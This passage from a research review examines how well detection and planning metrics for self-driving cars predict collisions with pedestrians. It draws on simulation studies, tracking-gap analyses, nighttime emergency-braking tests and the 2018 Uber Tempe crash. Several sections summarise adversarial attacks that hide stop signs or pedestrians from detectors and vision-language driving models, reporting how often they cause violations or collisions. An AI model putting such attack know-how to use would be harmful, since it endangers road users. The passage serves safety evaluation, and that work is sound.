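| mAP | 0.699 | 0.21 to 0.91 |
| NDS | 0.806 | 0.43 to 0.94 |
| mAUSC | 0.814 | 0.45 to 0.95 |
| NDS-USC | 0.925 | 0.75 to 0.98 |

This experiment examines the danger more directly than the CARLA one because every run includes an encounter with a pedestrian. The detector found the pedestrian in most runs, so accurate placement mattered, but in some it missed them completely. That may be why the combined score did best.

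The evidence for NDS-USC is still thin. Ten of the twelve models were retrained versions of a single detector, so the true intervals are wider than those in the table. It is also unclear whether better coverage of pedestrians caused the difference. The safety-oriented training raised mAUSC over all classes from 75.7% to 78.5%, but the score for pedestrians, the only people at risk in the simulation, barely rose, from 0.729 to 0.732.

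USC stops improving once a box covers the object, so it cannot rank two boxes that both do. Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *EC-IoU*, introduced a graded alternative that keeps the form of IoU but gives more weight to the near side of the object. In the view from above, each point of the true box gets the weight

ω = (distance from the car to the box's centre / distance from the car to the point)^α,

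where α sets how strongly nearness counts. With W(D) for the area of a region D after weighting,

EC-IoU = W(P ∩ G) / [W(G) + area(P) − area(P ∩ G)].

For example, suppose a car occupies the road from 8 to 12 m ahead. Two predicted boxes are the right size, but one is a metre too close and the other a metre too far. Ordinary IoU is 0.60 for both. With α = 2 and distance measured only along the road, EC-IoU is 0.66 for the closer box and 0.54 for the farther one.

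Liao and colleagues later added EC-IoU to the training of SparseDrive. Averaged over ten training runs, the collision rate fell from 0.111% to 0.086% with α = 2 and to 0.078% with α = 4, the reduction of nearly 30% mentioned earlier. Within this one design, the collision rate improved even though the detection score, NDS, dropped from 52.4% to 51.5%.

They measured that rate in open loop, on nuScenes recordings. In absolute terms, the improvement is about three collisions in 10,000 checks.

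*iPad* (2025) gives a reason for caution about open-loop collision rates. It tests 20 saved copies of each of two variants of an end-to-end driving model, both on recordings (open loop) and in closed-loop simulation. Copies that did better on the open-loop collision measures tended to drive worse in closed loop. According to the paper, the likely cause is that recorded road users, unlike real ones, do not respond to the car. The SparseDrive result may well hold in closed loop, but it is not evidence of how many real or simulated crashes the training would prevent.

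The correlation from the parking experiment has also served as the basis for a larger estimate. Liao and colleagues assumed an intersection with 5.48 collisions a year and asked how many fewer there would be if roadside sensors helped the cars. They multiplied the gain in a detection score by

β = ρ · (σ_collisions / σ_score),

with ρ = −0.8, a value guided by the parking results, σ_score = 5 and σ_collisions = √5.48. A gain of 7.5 points then removes 2.81 collisions a year, about half of the total. They say openly that the estimate rests on strong assumptions. One of them is hard to defend, because √5.48 is the chance variation in a yearly count at one intersection, and better detection does not cause chance variation. The formula also breaks down for safer intersections. With one collision a year, the same gain in detection would remove 1.2.

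### Scores for models that output a steering angle or a path

Developers often judge end-to-end models by how far their steering or planned path is from an expert driver's. Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018), in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, were among the first to test whether such errors predict driving quality. They trained 45 models to steer in the CARLA simulator and had each attempt 25 trips at several stages of training. Among the better half of the models, mean squared steering error correlated at only 0.39 with the share of trips completed.

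Two of the models had similar average steering errors, but one crashed in every trial while the other completed most trips. The first typically crashed because it turned at the wrong moment or in the wrong direction. One large error in a bend barely changes an average over hours of driving, but it is enough to cause a crash.

The choice of test images strongly affected the correlation. Adding noise to the expert's steering, which shows the car recovering from small deviations, raised it to 0.54. Adding images from two cameras that faced 30 degrees left and right raised it to 0.77. A model eventually drifts off the expert's path, and a recording of perfect driving can't be used to test what it does then. Changing the formula to count only errors above a threshold that grew with the expert's steering angle also helped, though less, giving a correlation of 0.64.

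However, the models in this study controlled only the steering. An automated expert that knew the exact position of every pedestrian controlled the throttle and brake, so the experiment did not test whether an offline score predicts how well a model brakes for people.

In *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving*, Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar (2025) repeated the test with newer models that controlled the whole car. They drove 82 variants of one design on the CARLA benchmark that Schreier and colleagues had used. The variants differed in network size, sensors, length of training and dropout (switching off random parts of a network). The threshold-based error that had done well in 2018 correlated at 0.56 with the driving score, and another of the 2018 measures correlated at only 0.22.

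Their own proposal gives more weight to images on which the model is unsure. They run the model several times on image i with dropout and take the variance u_i of its outputs. The uncertainty-weighted error is then

UWE = Σ_t β_t · mean over images i of [u_i^γ · L_t(i)],

where L_t is an ordinary error, such as the squared difference from the expert's action, γ sets how much uncertainty counts, and β_t is the weight of each error. The idea is that recorded driving is almost entirely uneventful, so a plain average mostly measures easy moments. A pedestrian stepping out is rare, and a model is more likely to be unsure about it.

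The correlation with the driving score was 0.69, the best of any offline measure Aich and colleagues tested with dropout. It rose to 0.80 when they estimated uncertainty from several separately trained models, which takes more computing. They optimised the weights β_t, which may have helped the score fit these particular models. The method also gives little weight to an error when a model is confidently wrong about a person, because the variance is small.

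They also tried the measure on a small remote-controlled car on a pedestrian plaza, where three people crossed its route. The measure correlated best with the share of successful runs, but plain action error correlated better with the driving score.

Newer open-loop benchmarks no longer rely on the distance to an expert's path. NAVSIM, for example, checks a four-second plan for collisions, leaving the road and progress, and combines the results in one score. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) collected published results for models tested on both NAVSIM and Bench2Drive, a closed-loop benchmark built on CARLA. The rank correlation between the two overall scores was 0.90 across eight models. Between distance to the expert's path and the Bench2Drive score, the correlation was −0.36 across seven models, too weak to distinguish from chance.

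Of the parts of the NAVSIM score, progress along the route had a correlation of 0.83 with closed-loop driving, but the collision measure had a correlation of only 0.45. All eight models scored between 97.8 and 99.5 on the collision measure, which left little variation to correlate with closed-loop driving. SafeDrive did best on the collision measure but ranked third on the overall NAVSIM score and fifth in closed loop, where Wang and colleagues say it lost points for driving too slowly.

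The outcome measure is partly responsible. As Schreier and colleagues describe CARLA's scoring rules, hitting a pedestrian multiplies the score for a route by 0.50, hitting a vehicle by 0.60 and driving too slowly by 0.70. A car penalized twice for slowness has its score multiplied by 0.49 (0.70 × 0.70), so it scores lower than a car that hits a pedestrian and otherwise drives well. An offline score that accurately predicts the CARLA score may therefore not predict harm to people well. Collision counts, which Schreier and colleagues also reported, avoid this problem.

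### Segmentation masks in the driving loop

All the studies described so far use bounding boxes or models that output driving commands. Few researchers have put different segmentation networks into a simulated car.

In *Label Efficient Visual Abstractions for Autonomous Driving*, Behl, Chitta and colleagues (2020) trained a driving model that receives only a segmentation mask, the car's speed and a command such as "turn left". One version used masks from a network trained on 6,400 finely labelled images with 14 classes, which would take about 7,500 hours to label. It completed 50% of its trips in an unfamiliar town. Another version used coarser masks with six classes, in which vehicles and pedestrians were simple rectangles. These masks came from a network trained on 1,600 images, which would take about 50 hours to label, and the driving model completed 58% of its trips there.

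The six classes were road, lane marking, vehicle, pedestrian, green light and red light. The larger set also separated buildings, fences, walls and vegetation, which a driver has little need to tell apart. Mean IoU over the 14 classes weights each of these as heavily as pedestrians. When Behl and colleagues used perfect masks from the simulator, cutting the classes from 14 to seven or six still slightly improved driving, but cutting them to five caused many failures. For this driving model, choosing the right classes mattered more than precise outlines. The success rate does not measure how often the model hit people, since a trip could also fail because it hit a car or a wall or ran out of time.

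Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Reinforced Wasserstein Training for Severity-Aware Semantic Segmentation in Autonomous Driving*, did count collisions with people separately. They trained segmentation networks with a loss that depends on which classes the network confuses. For a pixel whose true class is j,

L = Σ_i s_i · f(d(i, j)),

where s_i is the probability the network gives to class i, d(i, j) is the severity of mistaking j for i, and f is an increasing function such as the square. This is the expected cost from the cost-based decision rule, used to train a network instead of to choose its labels. Liu and colleagues did not fix all the severities by hand. They adjusted them during training, alternating with the training of a driving model in CARLA.

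The table gives the average distance driven between two collisions with a person.

| Test condition | Ordinary training | Severity-aware training |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar town and weather | 12.61 km | 30.43 km |
| New weather | 9.24 km | 28.25 km |
| New town | 2.53 km | 7.82 km |

Collisions with people became two to three times rarer, which is the most direct evidence in these studies that mask quality affects whether people are hit. But this doesn't show that mIoU would have picked the wrong network, because ordinary pixel scores also improved with severity-aware training. On Cityscapes, the same type of network, trained with hand-chosen severities, improved its mIoU from 58.3% to about 69% and its person IoU from 65.5% to about 91%.

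In another test, Liu and colleagues replaced the segmentation network in a driving system built by others. The distance between collisions of any kind rose from 12.4 to 20.7 km. But the car covered only 31.9 km before the change and 47.5 km after it, which works out to between two and three collisions each time. One collision more or less would change the result considerably.

None of these experiments measured how the mIoU of many segmentation networks correlates with collisions when the networks are used for driving, as Schreier and colleagues did with the scores of box detectors. The case against mIoU therefore rests on arithmetic, re-scored recordings and adversarial experiments.

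### Why a correlation of 0.9 can miss a rare danger

Ordinary AP already predicts 86% of pairs correctly in CARLA, which challenges the case for consequence-based scores. A more complicated score may add very little when a developer is choosing between a poor detector and a good one.

AP is less useful for comparing detectors with similar scores. Even with a correlation of 0.903, the standard deviation of the collision count among detectors with exactly the same AP would still be about 43% of its value among all detectors. When two candidates differ by half a point of AP, as competing detectors often do, the score is not much better than chance at predicting which one will crash less.

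People also make up a small share of simulated collisions. With ordinary training and in familiar conditions, the car in Liu and colleagues' experiment hit a person every 12.61 km, another car every 0.84 km and a static object every 0.45 km, or about 15 cars and 28 objects for each person. The larger CARLA study counted all collisions together. If its mix was similar, its correlation mainly reflects how well detectors prevent crashes with cars and objects.

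The distances are also short, at 54 km per detector (36 routes of 1.5 km). A car that hit a pedestrian every 1,000 km on average, which would be intolerable on a real street, would have a 95% chance of driving those 54 km without hitting anyone. A detector that fails only on people with umbrellas, or only on children between parked vans, could therefore have a high AP and cause no collisions in the simulator.

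More careful simulations also produce too few collisions to compare pipelines reliably. Pham Cong and colleagues tested their method for re-examining parts of an image in closed-loop simulation, driving 155 routes three times with each perception pipeline. After they excluded side and rear impacts and collisions that arose too late for braking to help, their method had 2 preventable collisions in 465 drives, and the other pipelines had between 5 and 8 each. If two pipelines were equally safe, ten collisions would still split 2 to 8, or more unevenly, about 11% of the time. The team therefore describes the experiment as a test of braking behaviour, not driving safety. Missed braking episodes are more frequent than collisions, and their method did significantly better on that measure than two of the other pipelines.

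Ordinary scores may not work equally well for every perception task. *Towards Driving-Oriented Metric for Lane Detection Models* (Sato, 2022) reports strongly negative correlations, −0.55 or lower, between the standard accuracy scores for lane detectors and a driving-based measure of how far a car strays sideways. The paper concludes that some improvements in the standard scores may have made driving worse. Lane detection differs from finding people, but its scores are more like mIoU than a lidar detector's AP is, because they also count points in an image that match human labels.

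## When a missed detection becomes a crash: whole-system experiments

Comparisons of many detectors show that worse detection tends to go with more collisions, but they don't show which misses cause the collisions. To find out, researchers keep the rest of the driving system fixed, introduce chosen errors into its perception and record what the vehicle does. In these experiments, a miss usually leads to a crash only if it lasts too long for the later software to fill the gap and happens when the vehicle needs to brake.

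### How tracking bridges a gap

When a detector misses an object for one frame, the tracker predicts where the object should be and keeps tracking it. *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough* (Jia, Lu and colleagues, 2019) describes the two settings that control this. The tracker starts a new track only after the detector has found an object in H frames, and deletes the track after R frames in a row without a match. One published recommendation sets H to 0.2 seconds of video and R to two seconds, or 6 and 60 frames at 30 frames per second.

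Other systems delete a track sooner. *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2023) lists settings from two driving systems and a research paper that do so after 5, 6 or 40 frames without a detection. If a detector misses an object in each frame independently with probability p, the chance that it misses the object in all of the next R frames is p^R.

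| Share of frames missed | Chance of missing the next 6 | Chance of missing the next 60 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.6% | Below one in a billion |
| 70% | 12% | Below one in a billion |
| 90% | 53% | 0.2% |
| 98% | 89% | 30% |

A detector that misses a pedestrian in 90% of frames could therefore lose them quickly in one system and hardly ever in another. Real misses tend to come in runs, so long gaps are more common than the table suggests. Tracking also can't help with a person the detector has never found, because there is no track to continue.

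A tracker's long memory does not protect against every attack. Jia and colleagues found that when attacks fooled the detector in three consecutive frames, those aimed only at the detector succeeded in at most 25% of cases, while one designed with the tracker in mind succeeded in nearly all cases. They tested the attacks on 20 recorded video clips, so the results show tracking failures but not crashes.

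### Length and timing of the gap

*Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) gives an example of a car approaching a stopped vehicle. The tracker loses the vehicle after nine consecutive misses, and five more lead to a crash. If a detector missed eight frames out of every nine, the tracker would never lose the vehicle, although recall would be 11%. Another detector might miss the vehicle in only 14 frames of an hour's driving, which is a recall of 99.97% at 12 frames per second, but the car would crash if those frames came in a row at the wrong moment.

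Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues (2020), in *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles*, tested in simulation how perception errors affect Apollo, Baidu's driving system. They bypassed Apollo's perception and gave its planner a list of the true objects with chosen errors. In one scenario, the car followed another vehicle, which vanished from the list for random periods, to a red light. Collisions became rarer as the share of frames that listed the vehicle rose to about 75%, but not beyond that. The length of the gaps mattered much more. Even when few frames listed the vehicle, the car could avoid a collision if each gap was short.

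Short interruptions were more dangerous when a pedestrian crossed the road. Detections of the pedestrian reached the planner in every frame, so recall was 100%, but the simulated tracker sometimes treated the pedestrian as a new obstacle. As the probability of this approached 50%, Apollo could no longer estimate the pedestrian's speed, did not predict that they would enter the car's path, and did not brake. In the first scenario, the other vehicle was already in the car's path, so its position alone was enough reason to brake.

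Some collisions in these tests had causes other than perception. Apollo failed to handle a pedestrian standing in the road even when it received the pedestrian's exact position, which points to a weakness in the planner.

The traffic situation determines whether a gap matters at all. Oboril, Buerkle and colleagues (2022), in *MTBF Model for AVs*, estimate the rate of collisions as

collision rate = rate of severe perception errors × probability of a dangerous situation.

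For misses while following another vehicle on German motorways, Oboril and colleagues put the second factor at about 20%. They combined this with results from a lidar detector that had produced three severe misses, lasting 17 frames in total, in 1.4 hours of recordings. The result is one severe collision every 25 minutes if each frame counts as a separate error, or one every 2.4 hours if each miss does. Neither figure describes a real vehicle, since the team used a single academic detector and assumed that every missed object was standing still. But the choice of what to count changes the result by a factor of almost six on the same recordings. The team acknowledges this problem and plans to include duration in a later version.

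### A vehicle that disappears for 0.4 seconds

In *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks*, Ganiuly, Bolatbek and Smaiyl (December 2025) measured how such gaps affected emergency braking in a simulated car that relied on lidar. They altered the detector's output in ways that earlier attacks had been shown to cause, rather than attacking the sensor itself.

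The car had two simple controllers. One kept a gap of at least 1.8 seconds to the vehicle ahead, and the other braked hard when the estimated time to collision fell below 1.2 seconds. According to the study, such controllers assume that perception errors are rare, brief and unrelated from one moment to the next.

Without perception errors, the car had no collisions when following another vehicle on the highway. When the vehicle ahead disappeared from perception for more than 0.4 seconds, the car hit it in 27.3% of runs. The controller treated the reappearing vehicle as a new object and restarted its assessment, which delayed braking by 0.6 seconds on average.

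If the vehicle ahead keeps a constant speed, the earlier formula for the last moment to brake shows why such a delay can matter. At 6 m/s², the hardest braking in the error-free runs, a car that starts braking 1.2 seconds before impact can avoid a crash at closing speeds up to 14.4 m/s (52 km/h). If it starts 0.6 seconds later, the limit falls to 7.2 m/s (26 km/h). The same delay is therefore harmless at low closing speeds but causes a crash at high ones.

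The team also tried a more cautious controller that slowed the car when detections became unstable. With no change to perception, the share of runs with a collision fell from 27.3% to 9.4%, while travel time rose by 6.8%. Responding better to uncertainty can prevent some of the crashes that missed detections would otherwise cause.

The 0.4-second figure is not a general safety limit. A tracker with a two-second memory might have kept track of the vehicle through the same gap, and the experiments included only vehicles, not pedestrians. The reported baseline is also inconsistent. The lowest time to collision in any error-free run was 1.6 seconds, yet emergency braking, which should start only below 1.2 seconds, occurred in 6.1% of those runs.

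### Stop signs: the same attacks at two levels

Wang, Luo and colleagues asked whether published attacks that hide stop signs from a detector also make a car drive past the stop line. They tested five pairings drawn from three attacks and four detectors. First they filmed printed copies of the altered signs from a real road, at distances from 45 m to 4 m, and measured how often each detector found them. Then, in a simulator where a complete system with a tracker, planner and controller drove the car, they removed detections to match those rates.

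The attacks succeeded in 5% to 71% of cases at component level, but at system level they caused no violations at 25, 30 or 35 mph in cases where the system handled an ordinary sign correctly. The tracker had always registered the sign before the car reached its minimum braking distance.

Much of the component-level success came from distances where missing a sign hardly mattered. The 5% result came entirely from signs more than 40 m away. The 71% result is an average over nine distance ranges, and in five of them, all beyond 20 m, the detector could not find an unaltered sign either. By the same calculation, an unaltered stop sign would have a "success rate" of 66%.

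The researchers then redesigned two of the attacks to account for the whole driving system, and the violation rate rose by around 70 percentage points on average. In the table, "critical distances" are distances where a missed detection can still affect whether the car stops in time.

| Detector and attack | Success at all distances | Success at critical distances | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|
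| YOLO v2, published | 71% | 33% | 0% |
| YOLO v2, redesigned | 88% | 85% | 100% at 25 mph |
| YOLO v3, published | 53% | 34% | 0% |
| YOLO v3, redesigned | 70% | 66% | 40% at 25 mph, 100% at 30 mph |
| YOLO v5, published | 41% | 27% | 0% |
| YOLO v5, redesigned | 62% | 57% | 10% at 25 mph, 80% at 30 mph, 100% at 35 mph |

Each violation rate comes from only ten runs, and the 10% result required a further change to the attack. Still, a jump from no violations to ten in ten is far too large to be chance. The driving system protected against a weak detector only when the attacks were not designed to defeat that protection, a limit that the first result alone would not have revealed.

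With YOLO v5 at 35 mph, one of the published attacks did cause violations when the car braked at 3.4 m/s² instead of 6 m/s². They occurred in 20% to 50% of runs, depending on the tracker. The detector and the sign were the same, but with gentler braking the car needed about 36 m to stop instead of 20 m, so it had to recognise the sign earlier. The attack made the detector miss the sign in nearly every frame at 36 m but in only 12% of frames between 20 and 25 m.

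The simulation may also have understated the strength of the published attacks. It removed detections at random, at the rate measured for each distance, but a real detector often misses an object several times in a row, and a tracker is less able to bridge those gaps.

### Pedestrians

Wang, Luo and colleagues repeated the test with a published attack that hides pedestrians. This time the attack caused collisions without modification. The table shows averages over three detectors, with ten runs per detector at each speed.

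| Speed | Collisions, published attack | Collisions, redesigned attack |
|---|---|---|
| 25 mph | 7% | 57% |
| 30 mph | 53% | 93% |
| 35 mph | 80% | 97% |
| Average | 47% | 82% |

The paper's general conclusion that earlier attacks had no system-level effect therefore holds for its stop-sign tests but not its pedestrian tests. The pedestrian attack probably had an effect because it still worked at close range. Between 15 and 20 m, it made YOLO v5 miss the pedestrian in 37% of frames, while the published stop-sign attack made it miss the sign in 0.3%. Collisions became more frequent at higher speeds because the car had to brake earlier.

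These collision rates do not predict what would happen on a real street. The researchers applied the pedestrian attack digitally to recorded video, had full access to the detectors and tested a system that relied on camera detections alone. They suggest that cross-checking with lidar could make such attacks harder but did not test this. They also report no collision rate for pedestrians without the attack, so the underlying system may have caused some of the crashes.

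When a pedestrian steps out from behind an obstacle, the system has no earlier track to rely on. *CoPEM* (2022) simulated this situation 3,000 times with different perception set-ups. With longer delays, the car was closer to the pedestrian when it detected the danger, but a delay did not always lead to a collision.

### Commercial cars

Production cars can keep a detection in memory much longer than an ordinary tracker. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested four popular car models from 2023 and 2024 with altered stop signs and speed limit signs. Of 30 combinations of attack, sign and car, 28 failed in all three attempts and two succeeded in all three. The success rate was 6.7%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the attacks' original papers.

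The published success rates did not predict which attack would work. The attack with the highest rate on unfamiliar detectors, 89.8%, failed against every car. The attack with the lowest rate, 18.9%, was tried against one car's stop-sign recognition in versions computed with different detectors. One version succeeded in all three attempts, and another failed in all three.

The team traced part of the difference to how the cars store signs in memory. Three of the four car models could detect a sign for one second, lose it for a minute and still keep it in memory until they had driven past. An attack that hides a sign from such a car must succeed at every moment when the car could detect it, while an attack that creates a false sign needs to succeed only once. An attack that works on 50% of frames can therefore have a 0% success rate at hiding a real sign and a 100% success rate at creating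 a false one.

This memory would not work in the same way for pedestrians because they, unlike signs, move. The low test speed also made signs harder to hide. At 5 mph, the cars had about 22 seconds to detect a sign from 50 m away. At 35 mph, they would have had about three seconds. The researchers recorded whether the dashboard displayed the sign, not whether the car braked.

### End-to-end and vision-language models

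In an end-to-end model, detecting an object does not guarantee that the plan will avoid it. *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Xiong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) examined the plans of four such models on nuScenes recordings, counting any plan that came within a metre of another road user as a collision. Only 11% to 21% of these collisions involved an object that the model had failed to detect.

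They also cite closed-loop results for UniAD, one of the four models. In scenarios with a stationary object in the way, UniAD crashed in 87.8% of runs. When a simple rule braked for objects in UniAD's own detections instead, the crash rate was 9.6%. UniAD had therefore detected enough to avoid most of these collisions, but its planner did not use the detections well. The simple rule did no better than the planner when the other road user approached from the front or side, so these results don't support replacing the planner in general.

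Some newer driving models describe the scene in words before recommending an action. In *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures*, Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues (2026) attacked three of these vision-language models in the CARLA simulator as a pedestrian used a crossing. The models mentioned the pedestrian in 90–95% of frames without the attack and 21–48% with it. In this scenario and a highway one, the failures typically lasted six to eight sampled frames, or at least three seconds, too long for a tracker with a two-second memory to bridge.

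One of the models, LeapVAD, mentioned the pedestrian in 48% of frames but recommended the unsafe action, driving on, in 68%. These shares add up to 116%, so in at least 16% of frames it did both. Those frames would count as successes in a detection score. The study counted recommendations frame by frame, not collisions, so it doesn't show how often a car would have hit someone.

Persistence also mattered for false alarms. In *Dynamic Deception*, Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Gabriel and colleagues (2026) took patterns that a detector mistook for a stop sign and tested them on an end-to-end model in CARLA. The car did not stop in any of ten runs when the pattern was in view only briefly, but it stopped in up to half of the runs when the pattern stayed in view longer.

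Results from a single drive can be as misleading as results from single frames. In *Off the Rails* (2026), an attack succeeded against all four end-to-end planners on one recorded drive. But over a much larger set of drives, one of those planners had a collision rate of at most 3.7%. *AD$^2$* (2026) notes that researchers have done very little closed-loop testing of attacks on end-to-end models, so there are few results to compare with these.

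### What a component-level success rate can show

A component-level test can prove that a detector has a weakness and show at what distances. If an attack never causes a miss at distances where the car still has time to brake, it can't cause a crash by hiding the object from that detector. If it causes a miss in nearly every frame over that range, a car with no other source of information is in serious danger.

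Between these extremes, the average success rate is a poor predictor of what the car will do. In the stop-sign experiment, the published attack on YOLO v2 had a success rate of 71.2% and caused no violations at 25 mph, while a partly redesigned version had a rate of 74.2% and caused violations in 90% of runs. The average rose by only three points, but the rate at the critical distances rose from 33% to 55%, which was enough for the car to miss the sign.

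An attack's component-level success rate is therefore not evidence of whether a car will crash or stop. The same is true of the rate of ordinary misses. A recall of 95% could mean that the detector misses every pedestrian in one frame out of twenty, a gap most trackers would fill, or that it misses one pedestrian in twenty in every frame.

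## Track tests, crashes and recalls of real vehicles

A track test shows directly whether a car stops or hits the dummy, so nobody has to infer from a missed detection whether a crash would follow. But outsiders usually can't see the output of the car's perception software. If a production car fails to brake, it may have missed the pedestrian, mispredicted the pedestrian's path or followed a rule against braking too readily. Crash investigators can tell these causes apart when they obtain the car's internal data, which they sometimes do.

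### Reflective clothing

Most new cars have automatic emergency braking, which applies the brakes if the driver doesn't react to an imminent collision. In *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, Kidd and Spivey (2025) tested the systems in three small SUVs from model year 2023, a Honda CR-V, a Mazda CX-5 and a Subaru Forester. They did so for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research organisation that insurers fund. Each car drove at 40 km/h in the dark towards a pedestrian crossing while an adult dummy moved across the road. The researchers varied the street lighting (none, 10 lux or the 20 lux that US guidelines recommend) and the dummy's clothes.

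The cars hit the dummy in 59% of 167 trials. The Honda hit it in 84% of its trials, the Mazda in 88%, and the Subaru in 2%, or once. IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025) lists how much speed each car lost before reaching the dummy. A speed reduction below 100% means the car hit the dummy in at least one trial. These are the results for the Honda and the Mazda with low beams.

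| Dummy's clothing | Honda, no lighting | Honda, 10 lux | Honda, 20 lux | Mazda, no lighting | Mazda, 10 lux | Mazda, 20 lux |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0% | 9% | 39% | 30% | 31% | 84% |
| White | 0% | 95% | 62% | 38% | 33% | 32% |
| Reflective jacket | 0% | 0% | 0% | 53% | 58% | 62% |
| Black with reflective strips | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Each figure averages only about four trials, so some of the differences could be chance. Chance is a less likely explanation for the bottom row, where neither car slowed under any lighting. The strips in those trials ran along the dummy's limbs and joints, a pattern that helps human drivers recognise a walking person. Both cars slowed for the same dummy in plain black at 10 lux. The Subaru stopped in every run except one with the strips, when it slowed by more than 80%.

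Kidd and Spivey don't know the cause, but they suggest that the software may have treated the bright strips as separate pieces instead of one human form. They measured the cars' motion and filmed the displays, which can't show whether the software missed the dummy or detected it with too little confidence to brake.

A pixel or object score could have revealed the weakness if the test images had included people in such clothing at night. IIHS's own standard track test, whose dummies wear black shirts and blue trousers, did not reveal it, and the Honda had earned an "advanced" rating in the night-time version. Testing the whole car therefore did not make up for the narrow choice of conditions. Kidd and Spivey add that the fixed specifications for test dummies may encourage carmakers to design software around the dummy.

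Other cars have this problem too. AAA, a US motoring organisation, also tested the high-visibility clothing that roadside assistance workers wear. According to AASHTO Journal's *AAA*, the clothing's effect at night ranged from better avoidance to a complete loss of detection.

Counting collisions also leaves out how severe they are. The Mazda hit the dummy slightly more often than the Honda but would probably have caused less injury, because it slowed by 41% on average, against 22% for the Honda. By the injury formula in EPSM, a 40-year-old struck at 40 km/h has a 56% risk of death or serious injury, which falls to 25% if the car first slows by 41%.

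### What counts as a pass

Published success rates depend heavily on the definition of success. Streetsblog USA's *Four Things to Know About the Historic Automatic Emergency Braking Rule* (2024) reports that 11% of pedestrian braking systems avoided the dummy in every condition of an IIHS test of 2023 models. In AAA's night tests, the rate of avoided impacts rose from zero in 2019 to 60% in 2025. The cars and conditions differed, but the definitions alone could account for much of the gap between 11% and 60%. A system with an independent 60% chance of avoiding the dummy in each run has only a 13% chance of avoiding it in all of four runs.

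The US rule, Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard (FMVSS) 127, sets the stricter kind of requirement. Cars must avoid colliding with vehicles ahead and with pedestrians in several test scenarios at increasing speeds. According to *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026), automatic emergency braking systems must detect pedestrians in daylight and darkness and brake for them at speeds up to 45 mph (72 km/h). In one scenario, similar to the child between two vans, a pedestrian crosses from behind an obstruction. The regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), corrected an error in that scenario in *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (Federal Register, November 2024).

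European results often appear as a speed, which is easy to compare with a speed limit. Euro NCAP, which rates new cars for buyers, found that a 2017 Volvo S90 avoided a crossing adult dummy at up to 60 km/h, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB).

Carmakers do not yet have to comply with FMVSS 127, the US rule requiring automatic emergency braking. NHTSA issued it in May 2024 with a deadline of September 2029 and estimated that it would save at least 360 lives a year. An industry association sued in January 2025, and the court put the case on hold the next month. On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the deadline for major carmakers to September 2031 (*Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*). The proposal is open for comment, so the 2029 date still stands. Perez (2026), in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic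 Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*, reports that Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, called the delay unnecessary and dangerous to road users.

NHTSA's reason is that the technology has improved less than the agency expected. In its preliminary tests, model year 2025 cars had trouble consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in low light. Stopping distances explain part of the difficulty. Under the braking assumptions used earlier, a car needs about 14 m to stop from 40 km/h, the speed in the IIHS study, and 39 m from 45 mph (72 km/h). At the higher speed, the system must therefore recognise the same dark figure from almost three times as far away.

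NHTSA had planned to add pedestrian braking to its rating programme starting with model year 2026 but postponed this by one year (NHTSA, 2025), so buyers also have to wait for official ratings of it.

Nearly every new US car now has some form of automatic braking. IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026) reports that 20 manufacturers have kept a voluntary promise to fit it to nearly all vehicles up to 10,000 pounds (4.5 tonnes). But the Honda and the Mazda show that having such a system is little evidence that a car will stop for a person at night.

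### Tempe, 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test vehicle from Uber's self-driving unit killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The vehicle was a modified Volvo with lidar, radar and cameras, and a human operator sat at the wheel. It approached at about 45 mph and hit her at 39 mph (63 km/h). Its sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, when she was about 107 m away. The NTSB used the vehicle's data to reconstruct how the software had classified her.

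| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane next to the car's |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between standing still and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
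| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The software predicted an object's path from its past positions and from a goal that depended on its class. For a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane, the goal was to continue along that lane. An object of class "other" had no goal, so the software assumed that it would stay where it was. Each time the class changed, the software discarded the past positions. As a result, it repeatedly treated the woman as a stationary object while she was walking across the road. When a class lasted long enough for new positions to accumulate, the software treated her as travelling along the next lane, and neither this path nor the stationary one crossed the car's.

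The software never classified her as a pedestrian. She was crossing away from a crosswalk, and according to the NTSB the design made no allowance for people who do that. The software also assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk, although it could predict a crossing from the speed of someone it had continuously labelled as a pedestrian. A correct label would therefore have helped only if it had lasted.

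At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around her. At 1.2 seconds, steering around her was no longer possible, and the software detected an emergency. It then suppressed braking for one second, as designed, to allow time for it to verify the hazard or for the operator to take over. Uber told the investigators that it had added this pause because false alarms might otherwise cause extreme manoeuvres. After the pause, the software would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision. Hard braking could no longer prevent it, so 0.2 seconds before impact the software sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown.

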